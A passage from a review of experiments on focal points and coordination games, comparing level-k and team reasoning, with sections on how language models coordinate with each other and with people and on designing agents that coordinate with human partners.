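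Larger and more varied data also help. The clone trained on 240,000 Hanabi games was a far better basis for an agent than the first Overcooked clones, which were trained on a few games per kitchen. But even a large dataset can underrepresent some players. Hu and colleagues suggest that their agents did less well with experts partly because the data contained few expert games, since experts tend to play on other websites. Training in many kitchens adds another kind of variety, but the trials still took place in kitchens with the same rules and goal.

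Cui and colleagues object that a fitted model doesn't explain the principles behind human coordination, even when it predicts well. An agent that will only play Hanabi may not need those principles, but they would be more useful to an agent facing a task with no recorded human play.

### How the human partner reasoned

None of these trials was designed to distinguish team reasoners from level-k players. When two cooks meet in the ring-shaped kitchen, a team reasoner looks for a direction that both can take, while a level-1 player responds to the direction they expect the other cook to take. Within a second or two, each can see where the other is going and step aside, so an agent that gives way at the right moment will score well with either kind of player.

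To tell team reasoning from level-k, researchers need a choice that the two theories predict differently, and people have to make it before seeing what their partner does. The choice between the 0.9-point lever and the nine 1-point levers is an example. The Hanabi and Overcooked trials instead compared agents, and people's moves depended on what they had seen their partner do, on their skill and often on conventions they already knew.

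The high ratings for off-belief agents don't favor either theory. Those agents rarely waste a card they know they can play, which would please a team reasoner as much as a level-k player.

One of Carroll and colleagues' programs worked somewhat like a team reasoner. It planned the best moves for both cooks together, carried out its own next move, then planned again. It did well with a copy of itself but badly with a clone of human players. Much of its poor performance with the clone seems to have come from planning for a partner who moves as efficiently as possible. People are much slower, and they can be slow even when they reason as members of a team.

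The newest trial doesn't show how people reason either. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a human partner's skill from their agent's internal state, and this estimate loosely matched the person's own account of their experience. They found that the estimate reflected broad skill rather than the partner's specific intentions.

Researchers could in principle use the move-prediction test in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* to compare theories of how people choose. They could enter one model based on level-k reasoning and another based on team reasoning, and see which predicted more moves correctly. But because every game follows the H-group conventions, a model that only encoded those conventions could outperform both.

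## New tasks: which option people find obvious

Level-k theory and team reasoning can predict different choices in a task with no recorded human play. Level-k players who start from immediate appeal will favor whatever is famous or well liked. People who reason as a team will look for a rule that singles out one option, such as "choose the odd one out", and follow it even if nobody particularly likes that option.

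The option people favor is often also the odd one out. In a list of Shanghai and two little-known American presidents, for example, Shanghai is both the most famous option and the only city. Experimenters who want to tell the theories apart need lists in which the favorite is not the odd one out, and a way to measure which option people favor.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden published the usual method in 1994. The experimenters give people the same list under three different instructions:

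- Pickers choose any option, and nothing depends on which one.
- Guessers earn a prize for naming what a picker chose.
- Coordinators earn a prize for choosing the same option as another coordinator.

Picks measure primary salience and guesses measure secondary salience, so a level-1 player should choose as guessers do, and a level-2 player should choose whatever most guessers choose. If coordinators are a mixture of levels, few of them should choose an option that is rare among both picks and guesses, whereas team reasoners might all choose it. In Amsterdam, Bardsley and colleagues used a list containing Mannheim and four capital cities (Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid). Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that 17% of guessers named Mannheim, but 44% of coordinators chose it.

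The normalised coordination index measures how much a group agrees. If n people choose among A options, and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

A × Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over every option j.

For example, suppose 75 people choose among three options: 48 choose the first, 16 the second and 11 the third. Two people drawn at random then match 47% of the time. Random choosers would match 33% of the time, so the index is 1.41. The index is about 1 if people match no more often than random choosers, and equals the number of options if everyone chooses the same one.

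The index measures how well people coordinate with each other. An agent that knew how these 75 people had chosen would always choose the first option and would match 64% of them.

### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Bardsley and colleagues ran the experiment in both cities in their 2010 study, with different lists. The average indices for the tasks with text labels were:

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
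|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.82 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.20 |

In Amsterdam, guessers agreed only slightly more than pickers did, but coordinators agreed much more, so the coordinators can't have been just predicting each other's favorites. In Nottingham, guessers already showed most of the increase in agreement from pickers to coordinators. One Nottingham list contained Calais and four capitals, including Paris. Calais was the odd one out, as Mannheim had been in Amsterdam, but 51% of guessers named Paris and 61% of coordinators chose it.

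The two groups also differed in tasks where the options had payoffs but no meaningful labels. One of these had the same payoffs as Schelling's game, three 10s and a 9, so team reasoners should choose the unique option, the 9. More than 60% of coordinators in Amsterdam chose it. In the Nottingham version, which had five options, only 23.9% chose the unique option, close to the 20% that random choice would produce.

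Bardsley and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the labels. Several Nottingham lists included an option that almost anyone would expect others to like, such as "Saturday night" among five times of the week or "win money" among five prizes. People could coordinate on these by thinking about favorites. The Amsterdam lists offered fewer predictable favorites, so people needed another method, and they could coordinate by looking for the odd one out.

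The number tasks had no such labels, so this explanation doesn't apply directly to them, but people may have carried over whichever approach had suited the text lists. Since both the lists and the participants differed between the cities, the results can't show that people in Amsterdam are generally more inclined to reason as a team.

### Famous and obscure alternatives

Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people are good at sensing which approach a situation calls for. Gneezy and Rottenstreich found a kind of list on which people do badly, even though a simple rule would solve the problem.

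Students at the University of California, San Diego, could earn $5 by choosing the same card as their partner from a set of three. Each set named two American presidents and one Chinese city. The students shuffled their cards before looking at them, so they couldn't use the order to coordinate. A second experiment used photographs of three women and one man. Other students had to find the option that was different from the rest, and earned $5 if they and their partner both chose the one that an earlier participant had named.

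| Odd one out | Other options | Guessers who named it | Coordinators who chose it | Chose it as the different one | Coordinators' index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Two little-known presidents | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Shanghai | Two little-known presidents | 76% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |
| Shanghai | Lincoln and Washington | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Tianjin | Lincoln and Washington | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
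| Unknown man | Three unknown women | 33% | 57% | 87% | 1.57 |
| Famous man | Three unknown women | 71% | 90% | 86% | 3.27 |
| Famous man | Three famous women | 6% | 35% | 82% | 1.04 |
| Unknown man | Three famous women | 8% | 25% | 75% | 0.96 |

In every list, at least three-quarters of people could find the odd one out when told to look for it. They used it to coordinate when the alternatives were obscure, but when the alternatives were famous, no more than 38% chose it, and people trying to coordinate matched about as often as if they had chosen at random.

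Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people reason as a team when all the options are obscure, but think about salience instead when the options are famous. The photographs of unknown people are good evidence for the first claim. One of the women was the most common guess, at 41%, but only 23% of coordinators chose her and 57% chose the man. The Tianjin result is less informative because Tianjin was already the most common guess, so a level-2 player would choose it too.

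The second part is harder to explain with level-k theory. When the options were four famous people, 38% of pickers and 51% of guessers chose the actress Jennifer Lawrence. The theory therefore predicts that at least 38% of coordinators would choose her, whatever the mixture of levels, but only 27% did. Another 35% chose the only man, whom hardly any guessers had chosen. Apparently some coordinators were still looking for the odd one out while others chose by fame, so the two groups failed to match.

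Bacharach's variable frame theory doesn't fit all the results either. It assumes that people often think of "choose a famous one" but not of "choose an unknown one". It therefore predicts that everyone will choose an unknown man shown with three famous women, because he is the only man, but only a quarter of coordinators chose him.

Famous options are often well liked, so Gneezy and Rottenstreich ran a pilot with three airlines that students neither liked nor disliked. When told to find the odd one out, 82% chose JetBlue, but when trying to coordinate, only 20% did, and 40% chose each of its better-known rivals, American and United. Fame can therefore distract people from the odd one out even when they feel neutral about the famous options.

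Practice didn't help people find the rule of picking the odd one out. In a third experiment, groups played seven rounds and after each one saw what everyone in their session had chosen. Groups that kept getting the same list of two actresses and an actor improved from a median of 37% successful matches to 85% by switching to whatever had been most popular at first. The share choosing the actor, the odd one out, fell from 22% to 13%. Groups that got a new list each round, always with an odd one out, matched 42% of the time in the first round and 34% in the last. So an agent shouldn't assume that someone experienced at such games will look for the odd one out in a new game.

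Which option people find obvious also depends on whether they choose from a list or answer an open question. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe a study by Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden in which people tried to match on a car maker. They most often chose Ferrari from a list of five, but Ford when they could name any car maker. A short list makes it easier to see which option stands out, while an open question favors a typical answer.

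### Asking a language model what stands out

Neither theory specifies which cities are famous or which prizes people like. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it might be able to supply this information. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists to more than 20 models. They asked each question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options. Their main comparison covered seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

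When picking, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When coordinating, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam lists but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed more. On the Nottingham lists, the Llama models had a coordination index of 2.50 and the Qwen models 2.14, while Aharon and colleagues calculated 2.18 for people.

People and the models differed most on three of the Nottingham lists. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from the times of the week, but the models split between two answers. People chose "win money" from the prizes, with an index of 4.33 out of 5, while the models most often chose "win chocolate". People favored Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, but the models tended to choose whichever option came first.

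Some models found an option that was unique in a way few people would notice. When trying to coordinate, models often chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime. People mostly favored 2000.

Aharon and colleagues then added instructions. In the "culture" prompt, they told the model that it came from Nottingham (or Amsterdam) and that its partner was a person from the same city. The models then chose Saturday night almost every time, which raised their index on that list to 4.74. Over all the lists, this prompt brought the models' agreement up to the human level or above, although it didn't help with Florida.

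When a "saliency" prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models chose Ontario, the only Canadian province in the list, and reached an index of 2.86 on the coordination task. People's index was almost the same, at 2.88, but they had agreed on Florida, so a person and a model would rarely have matched. A high index among models therefore doesn't mean that they have found what people find obvious.

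### Matching people instead of other models

Aharon and colleagues also mixed answers from people with answers from GPT-oss-120B, one of the larger open-weight models. The table shows how the coordination index of the mixed group differed from that of people alone.

| Instruction to the model | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | −0.54 | −0.87 |
| "Culture" | −0.09 | −0.49 |
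| "Saliency" | +0.01 | −1.04 |

If half the answers in the mixed group came from the model, about a quarter of random pairs would be two people, a quarter would be two model answers, and half would be one of each. Without extra instructions, the index for Nottingham fell from about 2.18 to 1.31. Even if the model's answers agreed with each other no more than random choices would, the index x for pairs of a person and the model would satisfy

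1.31 = ¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × x,

which gives x ≈ 1.03. The model therefore matched people about as often as random choice would, at best. This was partly because the basic prompt told it that its partner was another language model. The "culture" prompt, which described the partner as a person, reduced the loss in both cities.

The "saliency" prompt removed the loss in Amsterdam, where coordinators had tended to choose the odd one out, but increased it in Nottingham, where they had favored what was liked or well known. An agent that always looks for the odd one out, as a simple team reasoner might, would make the same mistake the model made in Nottingham.

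Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning didn't clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. With the "culture" prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. When asked to choose a color, it chose red because the club plays in red. More thinking gives a model more reasons to prefer an option, but a reason helps only if the partner is likely to think of it too.

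The main comparison used models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models are much more capable in general, but they don't always coordinate better. Hayler and colleagues compared models on the game where one player signals whether they saw a cat or a dog. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option of removing the wall more often when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

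Language models did better at the Hint–Guess game, in which the meaning of a hint depends on the options available. Players coordinate partly by working out what a hint would imply and which options it would rule out. Hayler and colleagues found that models choosing one move at a time matched human scores and used the same strategies as people. Models that wrote a complete program in advance did poorly because they relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. So a model may be able to interpret hints as people do but fail to apply this ability when it writes a program.

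### Models that agree with their own copies

Language models can easily appear to understand focal points because they give similar answers even when they aren't asked to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name something, such as a city, a color or a positive number. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. People were paired with people and models with models.

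| | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Any two models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The percentages show how often two answers were the same. Most of the agreement between copies was already there when they had no reason to match. But the models also changed their answers to coordinate. For example, the number 1 made up 5.8% of their free choices and 78.8% of their choices when they were trying to match.

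These results don't measure how often a model would match a person. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that their partner was "another person", the models' written reasoning mentioned a human partner more often, but their rate of agreement with their own copies rose by less than one percentage point. Giving each model the age, occupation and other characteristics of a real participant brought its behavior closer to that of people, but large differences remained.

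*Theory of Scene* (2026) compares two ways for identical model agents to coordinate without communicating. Agents that reasoned from the scene they shared, which is a little like team reasoning, did better than agents that tried to predict one another, which is a little like level-k. But the agents were coordinating with similar models, and a person may notice different features of the same scene than an agent does.

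### Checks before choosing

An agent can start by estimating what people would pick and what they would guess others had picked. It could survey a few people or ask a language model to answer as a person from the partner's community would. If it uses a model, it should shuffle the options and reword the question, because an answer that changes with the order or wording is a poor guide to what a person will do. Hayler and colleagues found that renaming "light on" and "light off" as "red light" and "blue light" changed how some models played the same game.

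If most of the likely guesses agree on an option, the agent should usually choose it. Saturday night and Paris were good choices in Nottingham, even though people could have looked for an odd one out. The choice is even safer if the favorite is also the odd one out, as with Shanghai beside two obscure presidents or the famous man beside three unknown women.

If the guesses are divided, the agent should look for a single odd one out and check whether the other options are famous. If they are obscure, the odd one out is a good choice. In the Tianjin list, 64% of coordinators chose it, as did 57% in the list of unknown people. The agent should also check that people would classify the options as it does. It might classify 1979 as a prime number or Ontario as part of Canada, while its partner is thinking about the new millennium or a beach holiday.

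Fame is fairly easy to judge. In follow-up surveys by Gneezy and Rottenstreich, at least 89% of students classed Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai as prominent. Students agreed less about obscure options, with 34% to 49% calling Tianjin prominent. So an agent can usually tell when a list contains several famous options, but should be less sure that everyone will see the rest as obscure.

When several options are famous and the likely guesses are divided, no choice is reliable. Between 28% and 40% of coordinators chose the most popular option in such lists, and that option was only sometimes the odd one out. The agent should look for a way to communicate, or for a safe option that doesn't depend on matching. Hayler and colleagues used a language model to develop a similar written instruction for agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner.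 It improved coordination between copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, though such instructions can also make agents too cautious to form a convention during play.

An agent may also see a focal point where none exists. Aharon and colleagues asked models to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found on a map. Telling the models to look for places that stood out reduced the average error by only 11 meters across all cases. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a prominent feature, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 meters. But GPT-5.5 judged this from maps showing where the hiker had been found, which a search team wouldn't have known.

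## Changed payoffs: when each model stops predicting

An agent that knows which option people find obvious can still go wrong if the payoffs change while the labels stay the same. Level-k theory and team reasoning make these predictions for four such changes:

| Change | Level-k theory | Team reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The players come to prefer slightly different matches | People follow their own payoffs instead of the label, and match half the time or less | People keep choosing the option with the salient label |
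| All payoffs grow by the same factor | No change | No change |
| A unique option pays both players slightly less than two identical ones | Nobody above level 0 chooses the unique option | Everyone chooses the unique option |
| A mismatch costs money, and costs more if someone aimed high | People choose a cautious option | People choose the option that pays most if both choose it |

Level-0 players favor their own higher payoff in the first row and choose at random in the last two. A model fitted to earlier choices under a single set of payoffs would keep predicting the old frequencies until its developers collected new data.

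### Small conflicts of interest

In one of their 2008 experiments, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked University of Chicago students to imagine that they and another student each had to go to the Sears Tower, a famous landmark, or to the AT&T Building across the street. The *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"* lists the payoffs. In one version, students who met at either building received $100 each. In the other, meeting at the Sears Tower paid Player 1 $100 and Player 2 $110, and meeting at the AT&T Building paid the reverse.

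The students coordinated well when the payoffs were equal, but no better than random choosers when the payoffs differed. Faillo and colleagues point out that the Sears Tower stood out equally in both versions. The extra $10 made people less likely to use that focal point, without creating a rival one.

Crawford and colleagues also ran the test with real money and options called X and Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report the results:

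| Payoffs for a match | Chose X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A payoff difference of ten cents reduced coordination more than a difference of five dollars. The figures for the $5.10 game imply that about three-quarters of people chose the option that paid their partner more, but in the $6 game, 60% to 70% chose the option that paid themselves more.

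Level-k theory can explain this reversal. Suppose a level-0 player chooses their own higher payoff with probability p. A level-1 player who expects this earns 5p on average by giving way and 5.10(1 − p) by insisting, so they give way if p is above 50.5%. The threshold is 54.5% when the higher payoff is $6 and 66.7% when it is $10. If p is between 50.5% and 54.5%, level-1 players give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents but insist when they differ by a dollar. This explanation depends on p being in that narrow range, so a separate measurement of p would make it more convincing. But simple team reasoning predicts no reversal, because everyone should choose X in all four games.

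### Pies with an odd slice

Crawford and colleagues then added a third option. Each player saw a pie with two slices of one color and one of another, and had to mark the same slice as their partner. Team reasoning predicts that people will choose the odd slice in all four of the games below, because they can't tell which of the other two their partner would choose. The table lists Player 1's payoff first and uses figures from Faillo and colleagues.

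| Slices of the same color | Odd slice | Chose the odd slice |
|---|---|---|
| 6/5 and 5/6 | 5/5 | 90% |
| 10/5 and 5/10 | 5/5 | 83% |
| 6/5 and 5/6 | 7/5 | 29% |
| 6/7 and 7/6 | 7/5 | 7% |

The level-k model mispredicts the first two games. Most people chose the odd slice, though every player could earn more from another slice, and twice as much in the second game. Team reasoning mispredicts the last two. The third game is the same as the first, except that the odd slice pays Player 1 two dollars more. Player 2 is no worse off, but the share of people choosing that slice fell from 90% to 29%.

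People may have chosen the odd slice in the first two games for its equal payoffs rather than its color. Faillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen with similar payoffs but no salient label. Two options paid 6/7 and 7/6, and the third paid both players the same. Everyone chose the equal option when it paid 6.5 or 6 each, and 78% chose it when it paid 5 each. An equal split can be a focal point even without a salient label.

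### Eighteen games without labels

Faillo and colleagues designed an experiment to find out which payoffs lead people to reason in each way. In 2014, they had 126 students at the University of Trento each play 18 games with changing, anonymous partners. In each game, a screen showed three circles of the same color, with text such as "You get 10, the other gets 9". If both partners chose the same circle, they earned the amounts in it, in euros. Otherwise they earned nothing. The students learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one game drawn at random.

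In every game, two of the circles were mirror images of each other, such as 10/9 and 9/10, and the third had different payoffs. Team reasoning always predicts the third circle, because two players choosing between the mirror images have only an even chance of matching, and the third circle always paid each player at least 70% of the highest payoff in the other two. Level-k theory predicts that fewer than one in three people will choose the third circle in nine of the games, and more than one in three in the other nine. The table shows half of the games.

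| Mirror-image circles | Third circle | Chose the third circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 8/7 | 1.6% |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 9/8 | 5.6% |
| 10/10 and 10/10 | 9/9 | 13.5% |
| 11/10 and 10/11 | 12/9 | 19.8% |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 8/8 | 43.7% |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 9/9 | 69.0% |
| 12/9 and 9/12 | 11/10 | 69.0% |
| 11/9 and 9/11 | 10/10 | 88.9% |
| 10/9 and 9/10 | 11/11 | 96.8% |

Depending on the game, between 2 and 122 of the 126 people chose the third circle. Faillo and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the share choosing it fell on the predicted side of one third, the rate for random choice. Even by this lenient standard, team reasoning was right in only 11 of the 18 games and level-k theory in 12. The theories disagreed in nine games, where level-k theory was right five times and team reasoning four times. They agreed in the other nine and were wrong in two.

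Two features of the payoffs made people much more likely to choose the team's best option. The first is that the option pays both players equally. When the mirror-image circles paid 10/9 and 9/10, changing the third circle's payoffs from 9/8 to 9/9 raised its share of choices from 5.6% to 69.0%. Changing them from 8/7 to 8/8 raised its share from 1.6% to 43.7%.

The second feature is that the option isn't worse for the pair than both alternatives. Matching on 8/8 gives both players less than matching on 10/9. Matching on 10/10 gives one player less than matching on 11/9, but gives the other more. Of the people offered each equal option, 43.7% chose 8/8 and 88.9% chose 10/10. Faillo and colleagues tested the two features in ten comparisons. The share of people choosing the option rose as expected in all ten, and significantly in nine.

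People can also choose an option more often because it is less unequal than the others. They chose 11/10 much more often when the alternatives were 12/9 and 9/12 (69.0%) than they chose 12/9 when the alternatives were 11/10 and 10/11 (19.8%). In both games, every match is unequal and no match is better for both players than another. Level-k theory predicts the opposite difference because Player 1's highest possible payoff, 12, is in one of the mirror-image circles in the first game and in the third circle in the second.

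These changes are abrupt. When one player got a single extra euro, so that 9/8 became 9/9, 63% of the participants changed their choice. A model that learns from data and smooths its predictions between games with similar payoffs could miss this unless its data included many equal splits.

The game with two 10s and a 9 is a small version of the lever game. Only 13.5% of people in Trento chose the 9, compared with more than 60% in the similar game that Bardsley and colleagues ran in Amsterdam. Faillo and colleagues mention a possible reason. When Van Elten and Penczynski had people send messages recommending a choice in coordination games, very few of the messages mentioned that two identical options are hard to coordinate on. People who don't notice that problem have no reason to choose the 9.

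An agent can predict someone's choice better from the payoffs of the next game than from how that person reasoned in the last one. Sorting people into team reasoners and level-k players won't solve the problem, because nearly all the students followed level-k theory in some games and team reasoning in others. They differed somewhat in how often they chose the third circle, but Faillo and colleagues found no distinct types, except perhaps a group of less than 10% who always reasoned as a team.

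### Costly mismatches

In all these games, a mismatch paid nothing. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tested what happens when players can lose money. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers matched, each player won that many tokens. Otherwise, each lost as many tokens as the larger number.

A player who expects a partner who chooses at random should choose 2 or 3, which loses 5.2 tokens on average, the least possible. Choosing 10 wins 10 tokens one time in ten and loses 10 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 8. A team reasoner chooses 10 because it pays the most if both players choose it. Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64% chose 10 and 7% chose 2 or 3.

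The same people also played a version in which a computer chose their partner's number at random. Only 14% then chose 10, so they responded to the risk when they knew their partner's number was random. But only 11% chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1. Against a random partner, 1 is a worse bet than 2 because it carries the same possible losses and a smaller prize. If people can't work out the best response to a random partner even when they are told they have one, they are unlikely to coordinate by calculating it.

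Because 10 may simply have stood out among the numbers from 1 to 10, Bardsley and Ule ran three more versions with 90 new participants. The best number was now 7, 8 or 5, and people had to do some arithmetic to find it, which Bardsley and Ule expected would make them doubt their partners and play safe. Between 46% and 50% still chose the best number in each version, while between 4% and 25% chose the numbers that level-k theory predicts. The participants also played with a partner whose number a computer had set to the best one. Of the 35 people who changed their choice between the two conditions, 26 chose a lower number when their partner was free to choose, which is some sign of doubt.

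These results are strong evidence against a level 0 that chooses at random, but weaker evidence against level-k theory as a whole. If about 21% of people choose 10 because it offers the biggest prize, and the rest spread evenly over the lower numbers, 10 is also the best choice for a level-1 player. The players also had identical payoffs in every outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would take the same risk if they preferred different matches.

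### Larger stakes

People might take more care to coordinate when more money depends on it. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) had 288 students at the University of East Anglia each choose once between pieces of paper marked A and B. The researchers expected A to stand out as the first letter of the alphabet.

| Payoffs for a match | Chose A | Chance that two players match |
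|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 85% | 75% |
| £5 each | 83% | 72% |
| £15 each | 98% | 96% |
| £0.50 and £0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| £5 and £6 | 46% | 50% |
| £15 and £18 | 50% | 50% |

Higher stakes improved coordination only when the payoffs were equal, and only at £15. With unequal payoffs, people chose as if at random, even when a mismatch cost each of them at least £15. Neither level-k nor team reasoning explains the improvement. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change any level-k player's best response, and a team reasoner should already choose A when the stakes are low. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that higher stakes might make people more likely to reason as a team, but that doesn't explain why higher stakes didn't help when the payoffs were unequal.

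In *Coordination and focality under gain-loss framing*, Poulsen and Saral (2018) found that people coordinated less on a focal point when the game presented the money as losses to divide instead of gains, especially when the stakes were high.

### Claims on a bargaining table

In some settings, labels can still help people coordinate when their interests conflict. In tacit bargaining, two people want to agree without talking, but prefer different agreements. Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui studied this in 2013 with a grid that showed a base for each player and two discs worth money. Each player claimed one or more discs without seeing the other's claims. If they claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some games, each player had one disc closer to their base, which suggested an obvious division. In others, both discs were equally far from both bases.

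The review by Isoni and colleagues gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn:

| Values of the discs | One disc closer to each player | Both discs equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Distance still helped players coordinate when the discs were worth 6 and 5, although labels had failed with the same payoffs in the X and Y game. It helped less as the gap between the payoffs grew, and made no significant difference at 10 and 1. The level-k model of Crawford and colleagues predicts that distance won't help in any of the three unequal games, and team reasoning predicts that its effect won't decline, so neither theory fits all the results.

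When players prefer different matches, their payoffs are also unequal, so either the conflict or the inequality could explain why they coordinate less well. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with their pizza night game. A husband and wife have to choose the same one of two pizza restaurants, and she will enjoy the meal more than he does at either. The payoffs are unequal, but neither player has a reason to prefer one restaurant to the other. People agreed less often than with equal payoffs but more often than in conflict games, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. Conflict is therefore the main cause of the reduced coordination.

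Players can sometimes settle a conflict by using a difference between their roles. The review describes an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which the two players preferred different matches. Both players chose Player 1's favorite 19% of the time in the basic game. This rose to 62% when Player 1 moved first, even though Player 2 didn't learn what Player 1 had chosen, and to 96% when Player 1 could send a nonbinding message.

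Showing people what they have in common can also help them coordinate. Penczynski, Sitzia and Zheng (2020), in *Compound games, focal points, and the framing of collective and individual interests*, divided the payoffs of a conflict game into a part that both players shared and a remainder. Coordination improved when the shared part was prominent, though the conflict still reduced it somewhat.

### Does the game select the way people reason?

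Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to explain all coordination games. They think people can use either level-k or team reasoning, depending on the features of the game. Crawford and colleagues name both as possible explanations of their 2008 results. The messages that van Elten and Penczynski collected are more direct evidence, since they show people's reasons as well as their choices. Level-k reasoning was more common when the players preferred different matches, and team reasoning was more common when all matches paid the same.

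This view needs a rule for predicting how people will reason in a new game. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*. In their model, which fitted the earlier results, a conflict of interest makes people less likely to look for a focal point. They therefore expected people to coordinate better when they couldn't be sure that a conflict existed. But in the new results, players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players in an open conflict, and possibly worse. The model also predicted that players who didn't know which disc was worth more to either of them would do as well as players with equal payoffs. They did worse than players with equal payoffs, though better than players who knew only their own payoffs.

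Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, who defend level-k theory, still attribute the failures in the X and Y game to higher payoffs drawing players away from the label. But they acknowledge that some of the other results look like team reasoning, and they call for research on where each theory applies. They also argue that a simple, non-strategic level 0 makes the theory easier to apply to new games. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden dispute this, citing experiments in which the same level 0 did not work well across different types of game. Crawford replies to them in *"Fatal attraction" and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*.

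A level-k theorist could also try to explain why people choose equal splits by assuming that level-1 players dislike inequality. Faillo and colleagues consider this explanation but reject it for the game with payoffs of 10/9, 9/10 and 9/9. To choose 9/9 for that reason, a player would have to prefer 9 each to getting 10 while their partner gets 9, which means giving up 1 without their partner gaining anything.

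But the preference for equality could belong to level 0 instead. One of the level-0 rules that Wright and Leyton-Brown found useful was to choose the option that could lead to the most equal payoffs. If a little over a third of level-0 players chose 9/9 and the rest split evenly between the other two circles, a self-interested level-1 player would choose 9/9 to match them. The same rule favors 11/10 over 12/9, and it doesn't favor 9/9 when the other two circles pay 10/10, because all three are then equal. It therefore fits several results that seemed to require team reasoning. This explanation is an inference from two separate lines of research and would need a test on new games.

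An agent can use these results without settling the dispute. On either account, people are likely to choose the only equal split among unequal ones, and unlikely to choose a unique option that pays everyone less.

### An agent with no stake of its own

Both players in these experiments were people who could earn money, so what follows is analysis rather than an experimental finding. If an agent cares only about how much the person gets, it values each match at what that match pays the person, so the two have no real conflict of interest. If matching on A pays the person 6 and matching on B pays them 5, both want to match on A. If the person knows what the agent cares about, the two are playing a Hi-Lo game, and the person should choose A under either theory.

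But the person may not know that the agent shares their interests. They might see a payoff for the agent on the screen, or assume the agent works for someone with other interests. They will then choose as they would in a conflict game. The agent should predict their choice from the game they believe they are playing, but judge outcomes by what they will actually receive.

This can lead the agent to choose the option that pays the person less. With payoffs of $5 and $6, most people in the X and Y game chose their own favorite, so the agent should choose the person's favorite too. With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, about three-quarters chose their partner's favorite. If people treat an agent the same way, it should choose the option they think it prefers, because choosing their favorite would fail to match them about three times in four. People may be less willing to choose a machine's favorite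 than another student's, so developers would have to check this.

Equal splits raise a similar problem. If the person thinks the agent gains too, they may prefer a match that pays 8 each to one that pays them 10 and the agent 9, or the reverse, as 44% of the students in Trento did. If they know the agent gains nothing, the three matches are worth 10, 9 and 8 to them, so they have no reason to choose the 8. An agent that uses team reasoning should also leave out its supposed earnings when it works out what is best for the group.

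Developers could avoid most of these difficulties by telling people that the agent earns nothing and is trying to get them the highest payoff. Leaving people to guess the agent's aims may be no better than a known conflict of interest, judging by the players who knew only their own payoffs. People have to believe the statement, and they have to read it before they choose because they can't learn the agent's aims from its actions in a single simultaneous choice.

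## Partners of unknown background

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022), in *Coordination and sophistication*, imagine an American and a British driver who meet head-on. Each thinks it obvious which side of the road to take, and if neither knows where the other comes from, they crash. An agent that meets a stranger can make the same mistake even if it has the right theory of how people reason, because it still has to fill in the details for this particular person.

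To use level-k theory, the agent needs to know how common each level of reasoning is among people like the stranger, and what those people find immediately appealing. To use team reasoning, it needs to know whether the stranger describes the options the same way the agent does, and how likely the stranger is to identify with the pair. A model fitted to human data avoids these questions only if the data came from people like the stranger. A language model could supply some of this knowledge, but Aharon and colleagues found that such models fail on questions that depend on subtle cultural context.

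### Students and tax administrators

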